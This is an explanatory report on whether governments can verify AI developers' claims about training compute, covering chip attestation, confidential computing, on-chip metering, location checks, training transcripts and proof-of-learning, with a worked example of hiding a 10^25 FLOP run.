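# Assessing the technical feasibility of AI training-verification mechanisms

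## What is a training claim, and what does it take to verify one?

A training claim is a developer's statement about how it trained its models. It may concern how a particular model was trained, how large a training run was, or what training did not take place. Verification means checking such a claim when the checker has reason not to take the developer's word for it. Governments are the main audience for these checks. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which sorts the policies in eight proposals for international AI agreements, notes that some of those proposals also specify a compute threshold. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compared the approaches of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all of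 them rely on figures that developers report themselves. None has an independent technical check on whether a figure is right or whether a run went unreported.

### Training, compute and commitments

Current AI models are neural networks. A model's weights, which number in the billions for a large model, determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these weights. The software runs a batch of data through the network, computes the error, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this for weeks or months. The developer periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that a crash does not erase all progress. Inference is the use of the finished model, with the weights held fixed.

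Nearly all of this work runs on accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's H100. A run's size is usually measured by its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as multiplications of two decimal numbers. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early design for a complete verification scheme, puts OpenAI's GPT-3 at about 3×10^23 FLOP and Google's PaLM at about 2.6×10^24.

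Most proposals start from the accelerator chips because they are physical, scarce and countable, while anyone can copy data and code in secret. TSMC alone makes roughly 90 percent of the most advanced chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. But counting chips does not show what they were used for. As Shavit points out, training a harmful model takes the same hardware as training a useful one, and only the code and data differ.

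The code, the order of the data, the settings and the saved weights together form the training transcript, the record from which someone could repeat the run. Replay means rerunning part of the training to check whether it produces the recorded result. Developers guard this material closely, so verification schemes rely heavily on hashes. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string. Changing one character of the file produces a different string, and for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. A developer can therefore hand over the hash, keep the file secret, and produce the file later on request. If someone has changed the file in the meantime, its hash will not match the original. A hash used in this way is called a commitment. It lets a verifier detect later changes to the record, but not whether the record was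 accurate when the developer hashed it.

In the terms of computer security, the prover runs the machines and makes the claim, and the verifier checks it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the prover can be a company or a government, and the verifier can be a government body or a third party. Shavit models the prover as a "covert adversary", which would gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear to comply. Such a prover hands over logs, admits inspectors and answers questions, but cheats where the checks are weak.

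### Histories, sizes and absences

A developer's claim that it trained a given model on given data with given settings is a history claim. It concerns one object and one sequence of events, and the developer has an incentive to supply the evidence because the claim fails without a transcript. Baker and colleagues conclude that when a rule only requires someone to have done certain work, a verifier need only check that the declared work happened. The verifier does not need to know what the developer's other machines were doing at the time.

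A size claim states that a training run used at most N FLOP. Much of the evidence is the same, since a model's design and the amount of data it processed largely determine the amount of arithmetic. The difficulty is establishing where the run begins and ends. A developer could start from weights trained in an earlier run and declare only the later training, so a transcript could be accurate in every line and still omit half the total compute. Ansari lists distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and splitting a run across reporting boundaries as ways to get around a threshold.

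An absence claim states that no undeclared run took place, and it is much harder to support. The verifier can't depend on training transcripts, because a developer has none for a run that never happened and won't volunteer one for a run it is hiding. The verifier therefore has to work by elimination. To prove that no forbidden run occurred, Shavit's design relies partly on proving which runs did. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain that the checked work must leave too few unexplained chip-hours for a violation. They also suggest showing that the machines were incapable of the run. Engineers could, for example, wire accelerators into groups of about 128, with links to the outside that are fast enough for answering text prompts but too slow for training across groups.

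Both routes require completeness, which means that the evidence covers all the relevant machines and all their working time. If one block of accelerators is missing from the accounts, a hidden run may have used that block, however good the evidence about the others. Similarly, a machine with a perfect record from January to November could have done anything in December. The International Atomic Energy Agency makes a similar distinction in its nuclear inspections, checking separately whether a state's declarations are correct and whether they are complete, and Baker and colleagues built their framework for AI on that distinction. For a claim about one building, the verifier has to account for that building, but for a claim about all of a company's or state's activities, the verifier also has to deal with the possibility of undeclared data centres.

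### A worked example

A hypothetical facility, described here with round, assumed figures, holds 16,384 accelerators. Each performs 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second, which is 40 percent of the peak of about 10^15 that Shavit gives for an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. The operator claims that the facility hosted no undeclared training run above 10^25 FLOP during one year.

Together the accelerators perform about 6.6×10^18 FLOP a second, or 5.7×10^23 a day. At that rate, a training run the size of GPT-3's takes about 13 hours and one the size of PaLM's takes about four and a half days. A hidden run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy the whole facility for about 18 days, or 4.8 percent of the year.

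The operator need not use those 18 days consecutively. The same 4.8 percent could be 793 accelerators doing undeclared work all year while the other 15,591 do what the operator declared, or every accelerator doing 70 minutes of undeclared work a day. Both figures assume that spreading out the run loses no efficiency, which favours a cheating operator. A verifier who can account for 95 percent of the facility's working time has therefore not ruled out the run.

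If the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, the hidden run would take 48 percent of the year, and quite crude evidence might rule it out. The two cases involve the same hardware and instruments and differ only in the claim.

The margin also depends on the assumed efficiency. If the hidden run achieved 50 percent of peak performance instead of 40, it would need only 3.9 percent of the facility's accelerator-hours. At 40 percent, an operator with two such sites could split the run evenly between them and use 2.4 percent of each site's accelerator-hours. To guard against small violations that add up, Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer, such as setting the threshold for each separate check at half the rule's threshold.

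### Five links from claim to verdict

Getting from the operator's claim to a verdict takes five links, and an absence claim needs all of them.

The verifier first establishes which accelerators exist, where they are, and that none arrive or leave unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart propose registries, physical counts and cameras for this. In Shavit's scheme, an inspector compares a chip's serial number with the listed one, which also shows that the owner has not secretly sold it. At the illustrative facility, leaving 793 accelerators off the list is enough to make verification fail, regardless of any other evidence.

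The next step, capturing evidence, has to happen while the machines are running. The evidence can come from firmware on the chip, the training software's own log, a network tap that copies the traffic on a cable, or a power meter. In Shavit's proposal, the firmware saves a copy of the weights at random times, because a prover who knew the schedule could swap in false weights just before a save.

The evidence then has to stay intact, often for months, and usually in the prover's own storage. Commitments are the main safeguard. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes hashing all traffic into and out of a data centre and sending only the hashes to the verifier. Optical splitters on the outgoing line let the prover confirm that nothing else leaves.

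To interpret the evidence, the verifier has to turn it into a statement about training. A large model's weights are split across many chips, and the verifier can learn nothing from a single piece alone because it doesn't know the other pieces or how many there are. The piece becomes informative only if the prover supplies a transcript that leads to it and the verifier confirms, by replay or some other test, that the transcript is genuine. This check may require a separate computing cluster that both sides trust not to leak information.

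Last, a verification scheme needs an agreed procedure for resolving anomalies, because chips fail, logs have gaps, and a replay may differ slightly for innocent reasons. Without one, the scheme can flag anomalies but can't determine whether they are violations. Baker and colleagues set out escalating responses: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive access, a pause of the suspect machines, and partial penalties. Each step is more expensive or damages goodwill more than the one before.

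Two mechanisms recur throughout the literature, and they support different steps in verifying a training claim. In chip-level attestation, a chip signs a statement about its identity and the firmware or software it has loaded. Training-run logging keeps a transcript of the run for later checks.

| Link | Chip-level attestation | Training-run logging |
|---|---|---|
| Covering the hardware | Identifies the chips that respond; no help with chips missing from the list | Covers only the machines and runs that the prover chose to log |
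| Capturing evidence | Main use: shows which firmware or software a chip had loaded | Main use: records code, data order, settings and saved weights |
| Keeping it intact | The signature exposes later changes to the statement | Needs a commitment made at the time |
| Interpreting it | Limited: loaded software is not a training history | Supplies the material for replay |
| Settling anomalies | Can narrow down which chips to inspect | Gives investigators records to re-examine |

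Attestation and logging complement each other. In Shavit's design, attestation gives the verifier reason to believe that the chip is running the agreed logging firmware, and therefore to trust the log. Even together, they do not detect unlisted accelerators.

### What "feasible" means

A component is one part of a verification scheme, such as a signing key in a chip, a log format, or a replay program. An operational system is all the hardware, software, people and procedures that routinely turn evidence into a verdict. Papers in this field mostly describe components, and the careful ones make clear what their component doesn't cover. Cankaya and colleagues place their device within a four-stage pipeline and design it only to capture evidence. Others would have to replay the recorded work, judge whether it complied with the rules, search for undeclared hardware, and physically monitor the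 building for secret transmitters. The device is meant to keep the results of a covert workload from getting out, not to stop the workload directly. These limits aren't faults in the design, but they mean that a working prototype would still be a component rather than an operational system.

Feasibility is a property of an operational system, and it depends on the claim, the threshold, the adversary and how much error the parties will tolerate. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) comes close to stating a result in this form. It uses simulations to test whether power-meter readings can distinguish a facility running its declared inference from one running hidden training, when the operator has eight ways of hiding the training. The most effective method of hiding conceals the training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but over a day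 the power analysis still detects at least 87 percent of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run.

The size of the hidden run matters as much as those percentages. In their model of a whole data centre, the hidden run uses 90% of the AI load's peak power, while small background training runs use a total of 5% whether or not anyone cheats. A hidden run spread over a year on 793 of the illustrative facility's accelerators would be about as large as that background. The result therefore applies to an operator who completes the run in 18 days at full capacity, but hardly at all to one who spreads it over the year.

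Feasibility judgments that leave out these conditions are hard to compare. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected expert estimates for hardware-based verification between states, which ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. They state their assumptions, which are deliberately pessimistic and include that training loses little efficiency when spread over many small sites, and that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work that a treaty may have to cover. A regulator checking a domestic company faces an easier problem. They also quote George Shultz on tolerated error. As US Secretary of State, he told the Senate's treaty review in 1988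 that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification" and defended the missile treaty under review as good enough.

Five tests follow from this definition:

- Maturity: whether the mechanism exists as an idea, a laboratory prototype or a product in daily use. Engineers grade this in technology readiness levels, from 1 to 9.
- Errors: the detection probability for a violation of a stated size, and the rate of false alarms when nobody has cheated.
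- Security: whether the mechanism holds when the adversary owns the machines and can open them.
- Cost and staff: the money, the computing time and the trained people that the system consumes every year.
- Realistic trials: whether anyone has run the whole chain at scale, on ordinary workloads, with a capable team trying to beat it.

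## What does chip-level attestation establish?

Chip-level attestation comes from cloud computing. A company that rents accelerators loads its model and data onto machines that someone else owns, so it wants evidence beforehand that the machines are genuine and run the right software. The chip supplies that evidence in a signed statement about its identity and its firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the chip. Nvidia has included attestation in its data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of accelerator it sells) since the H100, as part of a feature it markets as confidential computing. The feature creates a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter.

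Proposals for verifying training use the same mechanism. A cloud customer relies on attestation for protection from the owner of the machines, but a verifier also has to guard against the customer, who chooses what software to run and is often the AI developer making the training claim.

### One attestation, step by step

Nvidia publishes only an outline of its GPU attestation procedure. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) reconstructs the procedure on an H100 by intercepting messages between Nvidia's software and the chip and comparing them with the company's patents.

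Attestation starts in the factory, where Nvidia burns a different secret key into fuses on each GPU. Nobody can change the key afterwards. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature made with the secret one, and Nvidia issues a certificate showing that the public key belongs to a real Nvidia GPU.

Secure boot prevents the GPU from running firmware that lacks a valid Nvidia signature. Each time the GPU starts, code fixed in the silicon checks the signature on the first piece of firmware before running it. That piece checks the next, and so on up to the software that manages the whole chip.

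The chip also measures its firmware by computing hashes of it. An outdated version with a known flaw may still pass secure boot because its signature is valid, but its hash will identify the version. The GPU then derives a second key pair, the attestation key, from its fused secret and the firmware measurements, and uses the fused key to sign a certificate for the attestation key. A chip that starts with different firmware derives a different attestation key.

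When the verifier asks for a report, its request should contain a nonce, a random number used only once, and the chip should include that number in what it signs. Otherwise the operator could save one good report and submit copies of it later. Baker and colleagues' design uses a nonce for this reason when a chip reports its stored records.

An H100's report identifies the driver and firmware versions and contains 64 measurement records, each with a hash of some component or configuration. The chip signs the report with its attestation key.

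To check the signature, the verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key back to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, since a compromised driver could supply a false one, and checks with an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. It then downloads the reference values for the stated versions from another Nvidia service, checks their signature, and compares them with the measurements. Any mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state.

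The GPU works alongside a CPU with a similar feature, such as Intel's TDX. The CPU runs the customer's software in a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the host cannot read. It also signs its own statement, which covers the software that the virtual machine loaded at launch.

### What the verifier may conclude

If every check on the GPU succeeds, the verifier can conclude that the chip signed the report after receiving the nonce, that Nvidia certified the chip's key and has not revoked it, and that the chip's measured firmware and configuration match Nvidia's published values.

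Even this conclusion depends heavily on Nvidia, which issues the keys, signs the firmware, runs the revocation service and publishes the reference values. Outsiders have trouble checking the rest. Gu and colleagues could not determine which of two security processors on the chip produces the attestation, because Nvidia named one in a talk and the other in its patents. They point out that this makes no difference to a cloud customer, since both processors are inside the trusted boundary. A foreign government that doesn't trust Nvidia would want to know much more. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could take over the right to approve firmware from the manufacturer, and that the two sides could jointly produce reference values by emulating a compliant start-up process.

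The report contains nothing about the model, the training data, or the chip's location or history. On the H100, the setting that turns confidential computing on or off takes effect at the next reset. An operator could therefore obtain a valid report in the morning, restart the GPU in its ordinary mode, train on it all day, and restart it in confidential-computing mode before the next request.

### From one chip to a training run

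If all 16,384 accelerators at the illustrative facility returned valid reports at noon, the verifier would have good evidence that they were all genuine GPUs running approved firmware at that time. But approved firmware runs whatever program the customer gives it, so the operator could start the undeclared 10^25 FLOP run a minute later without changing the firmware, and every subsequent report would still be valid.

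The verifier therefore needs a measurement of the workload code as well. The CPU's statement partly provides this. If the parties agree on a virtual machine that contains the training program, the verifier can check the virtual machine's hash. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how the CPU's and GPU's statements fit together. The GPU releases the keys for its encrypted connections only after the whole chain of evidence has been verified. But the CPU takes its measurement at launch, and a training program reads settings, data and often more code after that, so the measured program would have to hash and record everything it loads later. Someone would also have to read the program to look for loopholes, since a matching hash establishes only that it is the agreed program.

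Verifiers also need to turn evidence about single chips into evidence about a whole cluster. Baker and colleagues describe an attack in which an operator mixes compliant chips with malicious ones. The malicious chips exchange data without logging it, or a malicious CPU feeds unlogged instructions to a compliant accelerator. They propose that compliant chips require a certificate from every chip they connect to, or that the controlling CPU list all the chips in its cluster in the signed record, so that an addition or omission can be detected. Encryption between the chips can then keep other chips from joining later.

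A record of the chip's operations, or at least of its working time, has to cover the gaps between reports. To produce that record, the approved firmware must count or log the chip's activity, and it must stay in place. Baker and colleagues list several ways to establish that the firmware stayed in place, including an update that removes the option to disable secure boot, a hardware counter that advances whenever the chip runs without approved firmware, and challenges at random times that the chip must answer quickly.

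Random challenges look fairly promising for chips on the list. If the hidden run at the illustrative facility needs different firmware, one challenge to a random accelerator at a random moment has a 4.8 percent chance of detecting it. The chance is the same whether the operator uses every chip for 18 days or 793 chips all year. One challenge a week would miss the run in about 8 percent of years, and one a day would almost certainly detect it. This assumes a chip cannot return to its approved state before the answer is due, and the verifier treats a late answer as a failure.

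Chips that are not on the list never receive a challenge, so the verifier has to find them by other means. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose an international registry of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres. They are concerned about secretly manufactured chips and about stockpiles of legal older chips that lack the necessary security features.

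A lock on the chip could cover part of this gap. In one option described by Baker and colleagues, accelerators lose performance unless the verifier periodically confirms that they comply, so a hidden data centre would soon become useless. This works only for chips that have the lock, and it gives the verifier power to shut down machines as well as inspect them.

### How many GPUs confidential computing now covers

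Confidential computing now supports workloads on several GPUs, although it still falls well short of what a frontier training run needs. Much of the governance literature is out of date and treats it as a single-GPU feature. As recently as April 2026, Ansari wrote that it did not yet support multi-GPU workloads.

On the H100, the first releases covered only one GPU. Gu and colleagues had eight H100s in their test machine but could attach only one to a confidential virtual machine. Nvidia then introduced Protected PCIe, a mode in which one virtual machine controls eight GPUs and the four switches between them, and attestation measures both the GPUs and the switches. For speed, the mode leaves NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs, unencrypted, so someone who can tap those connections could read or alter the traffic.

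The next generation, Blackwell, closes that hole. In August 2025, Nvidia's release notes (Nvidia, 2025) listed only a single-GPU mode for the B200, the main Blackwell chip, but Nvidia now states that its B200 and B300 servers support confidential computing on up to eight GPUs with NVLink encryption. Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, trained two models on such a server, one with 41 billion parameters and the other with about 43 billion, each across eight B200s. Training slowed by 10 to 13 percent in their recommended configurations. They assumed the system was secure and did not measure how long attestation takes.

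Training across servers is harder because confidential computing stops network cards from reading a GPU's memory directly, as they normally can. Data has to travel from the GPU to the CPU, across the network to another CPU, and then to the other GPU. It passes through an encrypted channel that Asad and Grunseid measured at about 10 gigabytes a second per GPU. They did not measure transfers between servers, so their results don't show how much a larger run would slow down. A new standard for attaching devices securely to a confidential virtual machine should remove the need to route data through the CPUs, but their system did not yet have the necessary hardware and driver support.

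Nvidia's newest platform, Vera Rubin, extends the protected unit beyond a single GPU or server to a whole rack. According to VentureBeat, the system encrypts every connection across 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Nvidia, which sells the system, calls it the first rack-scale trusted execution environment and reports that racks are running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft and other partners. However, a customer can run a rack without turning on confidential mode.

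The illustrative facility's 16,384 accelerators would occupy 2,048 servers of eight GPUs, or 228 racks of 72. A run that used all of them would cross the boundary of every protected unit. The racks would have to attest to one another and protect the traffic between them, and the verifier would need a single record linking all the racks.

Larger units also don't solve a problem with the deployment mode Nvidia offers AI labs that operate dedicated machines, in which the lab's own host software and administrators remain trusted. Super Protocol (2026), a supplier of confidential computing, describes a "bare metal" version for racks of 72 Blackwell GPUs that requires the customer to build and secure the operating system and everything above it. This suits a lab that wants to protect its model from the owner of the building, but a verifier checking the lab would have to trust software that the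 lab controls.

Encryption can also hinder verification. Baker and colleagues note that a network tap can't interpret traffic that the accelerators have encrypted. They suggest disclosing the keys to a limited set of chips, or turning on confidential computing only for occasional tests.

### Workload certificates

Baker and colleagues propose that chips should sign certificates about the work itself. When loading a job, the operator declares whether it is training or inference, and which memory locations or data packets will hold the weights and the data. The code needs no separate declaration because the operator has to load it onto the CPUs anyway. System software, which secure boot restricts to an approved version, then compares the declaration with what the chips do. During training, for example, accelerators repeatedly combine their results to update the weights. The declared weights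 should take part in those exchanges and be the cluster's main output at the end.

The system software can run such checks itself and sign the result, or it can sign a log for the verifier to test later on a trusted cluster or inside a trusted execution environment. Either way, a certificate could link a finished model to specific code and data, which is far more than a firmware report establishes. The scheme needs secure boot and a protected signing key on the chips. Confidential computing is useful for private checks but optional, so the scale limits described above don't rule it out.

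The difficult step is recognising the model and the data when the operator wants to disguise them. Baker and colleagues explain that a cluster's inputs and outputs are a poor guide, because the operator can encode real weights in harmless-looking output and generate training data inside the cluster. They list this as an open research problem even assuming the system software is trustworthy. A limited open-source version of workload certificates already exists, but it does not provide the comprehensive record that an absence claim requires.

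For an absence claim, the operator must also be unable to hide a certificate. Chips could record how many certificates they have issued in a counter that can only increase, for instance by burning fuses, and report the count on request. Alternatively, each certificate could state how many accelerator-hours its job used, and the verifier could compare the total with the facility's capacity. The illustrative facility has about 143.5 million accelerator-hours in a year. If the operator suppressed the certificates for the hidden run, about 6.9 million of them would be missing from the total. This comparison works only if the verifier knows how many chips there are and the operator can't secretly run them faster than their rated speed. A third option is licensing, in which a chip could limit its own functions until the verifier acknowledged its latest certificate.

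All of this depends on security features inside the accelerator, and Baker and colleagues doubt that those in current chips would withstand an owner determined to defeat them.

### A guarantee processor beside the chip

Another approach moves the checking out of the accelerator. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a design called FlexHEG, which places each AI accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, much simpler chip, the guarantee processor. This processor sits between the accelerator and everything else. It can access all data and instructions that go in or out, as well as some of the accelerator's internal state, and it can encrypt and sign what leaves the enclosure. Its firmware could optionally enforce rules on the accelerator too.

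Compared with firmware attestation, chip-level attestation gives a verifier evidence about what the accelerator received and sent during the work. According to Ansari, the designers hope to support a count of operations that avoids counting the same work twice, hashes of the training data, and proof that certain operations did not take place. That proof again relies on accounting for all the computing time.

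The separate processor also eases the problem of trusting the manufacturer. Much of an accelerator's design is proprietary and changes with every generation, while a guarantee processor could be standardised and open-source. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each build one to the same specification. All traffic would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. The blocs would still need an enclosure that both trust, perhaps one enclosure inside another.

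*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers both integrated and retrofitted hardware. One option repurposes the network interface controller, the component that connects a machine to the network. The design also includes forming encrypted clusters, which a verifier would need to connect the records of many enclosures.

Everything that enters or leaves the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor. This would slow the system down, and Ansari found no published estimate of how much. The processor is easier to harden than the whole accelerator, but it is a single point of failure. Even with access to all the traffic, the processor still has to interpret it, so the obfuscation problem remains.

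Production also needs supervision, because a manufacturer could build devices that look right but contain a flaw. Aarne and Petrie propose testing a random sample in detail, for example one device in a thousand. If a batch contained 1,000 compromised devices, the sample would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one. If it contained only the 793 compromised devices that the operator of the illustrative facility needs, the chance would be 55 percent. Raising that to 95 percent would require testing about one device in 265, some of them destructively. This figure assumes that the tests detect every compromised device in the sample.

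### Counting operations on the chip

On-chip metering directly addresses how many operations a chip performs. James Petrie's design, as Ansari describes it, spreads thousands of small security blocks across the accelerator. Each block holds a usage allowance that falls as the chip works, and controls logic that the chip needs. When the allowance runs out, the block stops that logic until it receives a new signed licence.

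Ansari's claim that the design would take up "less than 1%" of the chip's area is reasonable. Each block requires fewer than 40,000 transistors. Most of these form the roughly 9,000 logic gates that check the licence's signature, which need about 36,000 transistors at four per simple gate. Ten thousand blocks would need at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100. Their share of the area could differ, because transistors vary in size and the blocks also need wiring.

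The main obstacles are integrating and securing the blocks, rather than their size. Each block has to control logic that the chip can't do without, and chip designers would have to add it without disrupting the timing of that logic. The allowance has to fall at the right rate for the right operations, in every number format the chip supports. The blocks have no tamper-proof boundary, so the design relies on an attacker having to defeat thousands of them. The public keys for checking licences are hard-wired, which makes them difficult to alter, but replacing a compromised key could require new chips. Nobody has demonstrated a working prototype.

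Even a perfect meter would measure only how much computation the chips performed, not what it was used for. At full use, the illustrative facility performs about 2.1×10^26 FLOP in a year, more than twenty times the threshold in the operator's claim. That total would be the same for one large training run, fifty small ones, or a year of answering users' questions. But a measured total would give the verifier a starting point for ruling out uses by elimination. Without it, the verifier has to consider the possibility that chips declared idle were training.

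A cheaper version would use counters that already exist. The H100 counts floating-point operations, memory accesses and traffic over its connections. Nvidia provides these counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an adversary because firmware interfaces give access to them. Confidential computing may also make the counters harder to use. Asad and Grunseid found that Nvidia's profiling software stops tracing the GPU's work in confidential mode, since a detailed trace could leak what the mode protects. A verifier would need another way to get a signed total that reveals little else.

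### Location by signal delay

Some useful claims can be checked with much less evidence than a record of training. One such claim is that a chip is still roughly where its owner says it is, which matters for export controls and for the inventory of a declared data centre. Brass and Aarne, whose study Ansari summarises, propose that a trusted server at a known location send the chip a challenge and time how long the chip takes to return it signed.

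No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. A reply after 4 milliseconds means the chip is at most 600 km away, since the signal had to go there and back. Signing time and network detours make the true distance shorter than this limit. An operator can delay a reply to make a chip look farther away, but can't make it look nearer than it is. The verifier can get a tighter estimate by assuming the speed of light in optical fibre, about two-thirds of the speed in air, but an operator with a dedicated radio link could then make a chip seem up to a third closer than it is.

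The check needs a key that stays inside the chip, a fresh challenge and a reasonably fast signature, all of which attestation already involves. It doesn't need a measurement of the workload, a record that spans a cluster or a count of operations. Brass and Aarne think a software-only version is feasible in the near future. They estimate that several dozen servers would be enough, at a cost of less than $1 million over several years.

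At the illustrative facility, regular timing checks could reveal that someone had shipped some of the listed accelerators to another continent. They couldn't distinguish the declared building from a second one 50 km away, because the extra distance adds only about a third of a millisecond to the round trip, which ordinary network delays can hide. If the operator extracted a chip's key, any computer near the server could answer in place of the chip.

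## What does a log of a training run establish?

An attestation report identifies a chip and its firmware, but to check a claim about training, the verifier needs a record of what the chip computed. The developer usually keeps this record, so the verifier has to determine whether it is genuine and whether it leaves out any runs.

### Snapshots, transcripts and inspections

Shavit's design compares two records, one made by the chips and one kept by the developer.

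The chips' record consists of snapshots. At random moments, the firmware briefly halts a chip and copies the model weights in its memory. Each copy contains only that chip's piece of the model, called a shard. The chip sends the copy to the developer's storage and computes a hash of the copy. It then either keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server the verifier trusts. In the second case, the chip can't resume work until the server confirms that it received the hash. In the example calculations, Shavit assumes each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average.

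The developer's record of a training run is called the training transcript. It includes settings (hyperparameters) such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. At first, the developer hands over only hashes of the transcript.

Inspectors then pick chips at random from the owner's list, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. For each hash, the developer must produce the matching shard and a transcript that leads to it. The two sides load the full transcript onto a cluster they both trust, compare it with the earlier hashes, and test whether the training it describes would have produced the shard. If it would, they can run programs on the transcript to check that the training followed the rules, such as a limit on total computation.

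A shard is strong evidence because it contains millions or billions of numbers that all depend on the data, the data order and the settings, so nobody could arrive at the same numbers by chance. A developer shown a shard from a hidden run would have to admit to the run, refuse to answer, or forge a transcript.

At the illustrative facility, a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 289,000 accelerator-days. At Shavit's rate, the run would leave about 29,000 snapshots, whether the operator finished it in 18 days or spread it over the year, and the inspectors would need to find only one of them.

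Shavit's design requires the developer to keep transcripts of small runs as well as large ones, because a shard without a transcript could come from a run of any size. The firmware also has to find the weights, which different programs store in different parts of memory. Shavit suggests saving the compiled program with each snapshot so that inspectors can work out later where the weights were.

A snapshot also doesn't show how long the run continued afterwards. If a rule limits runs to 10^25 FLOP, a snapshot taken before the run reached that limit doesn't prove a violation, since the developer could have stopped training then. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the limit. A verifier can compensate by testing against half the limit.

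### Proof of learning

Repeating the whole training run would test a transcript, but it would take as much computation as the original run. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed repeating only selected parts. They intended the method for other uses, such as helping a company prove that it trained a model someone else had stolen.

During training, the prover does three things:

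1. For every step, it records which data items were in the batch, a hash of those items, and the settings.
2. Every k steps, it saves a checkpoint of the full weights.
3. At the end, it encrypts the record for the verifier, signs it and publishes it, with a timestamp if the parties want proof of the date.

The verifier then checks the record as follows:

1. It tests whether the starting weights look like random numbers from the declared distribution. If training began from an existing model, it asks for that model's proof as well.
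2. It measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints and selects the largest moves in each pass through the data.
3. For each selected segment, it loads the earlier checkpoint, checks the data against the hashes, and reruns the k steps.
4. It measures the distance between its own weights, W′, and the recorded weights, W. The segment passes if ‖W′ − W‖ ≤ δ, where δ is a threshold set in advance. One failed segment is enough to reject the proof.

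The verifier selects the largest moves because honest training tends to proceed in small steps, while a forger who doesn't know the real history is likely to need a big jump somewhere.

The threshold has to be larger than the error of an honest replay and smaller than the distance between unrelated models. Jia and colleagues measured both for ResNet-20, a small image classifier, which they trained for 200 passes of 390 steps each. Their two unrelated models had different starting weights and data orders. When they replayed single steps, the largest error was about 0.1 percent of the distance between those two models. When they replayed the whole run with the same starting weights, data order and settings, the error was about 95 percent of that distance.

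Replay therefore has to restart from recorded checkpoints, and the interval between them determines how strict the threshold can be. Saving one checkpoint per pass through the training data, as many developers do anyway, still kept the error well below the distance between unrelated models. Other researchers soon found ways to forge these proofs, described in several papers including *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022).

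### What a proof of training transcript adds

In an ownership dispute, the forger has the finished weights and tries to invent a training history for less than real training would cost. A developer that has broken a training rule is a more capable opponent, because it knows the real history and may be willing to spend more than the original run cost to hide it.

Shavit calls the stronger requirement a proof of training transcript. The verifier should almost always accept the true transcript and reject one that differs substantially in its data or settings, unless the forger spent an impractical amount of computation on it. Shavit defined this standard but left open how to meet it.

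In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) worked on the narrower problem of verifying the data but not the hyperparameters. They added two defences to replay.

The first defence takes away the developer's choice of starting weights and data order. A developer free to choose these could craft or reorder data so that training appears to lead to weights it already has. Instead, the developer must hash every item in the dataset, then hash the results together with a short random number. The final hash seeds a public random number generator, which determines both the starting weights and the data order. Changing one character in one document produces a completely different order. To claim a false dataset, the developer would have to find one whose prescribed order fits the existing checkpoints, and the authors know of no better way to do this than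 guessing.

The second defence uses memorisation. Just after a model has trained on a passage, it predicts that passage a little better than similar text it has never seen, and the advantage then fades. For a passage d and weights W, Choi and colleagues define

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d,

where loss is the model's prediction error. In a genuine transcript, M should peak at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the passage. The verifier can test this on 1 percent of the data without any retraining.

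Their main experiment used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. They trained it for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also examined published checkpoints of three models from the Pythia family, the largest with a billion parameters. The memorisation peak was clearer in larger models but appeared weaker near the end of training. They then simulated four kinds of forgery on GPT-2.

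| Forgery | What the developer does | What the tests found |
|---|---|---|
| Gluing | Joins the start of one run to the end of another, hiding the second run's earlier data | The weights jump at the join, and memorisation of earlier data breaks off there |
| Interpolation | Fills the jump with invented checkpoints, averaged from the two ends | The invented checkpoints have no memorisation peak |
| Subtraction | Skips 5, 50 or 95 percent of the declared data | The memorisation test distinguished even small omissions from honest training |
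| Addition | Adds undeclared data to one segment: 50 percent more of the same kind, or 5 percent computer code | The memorisation test missed it, but the weights moved unusually far and replay confirmed the mismatch |

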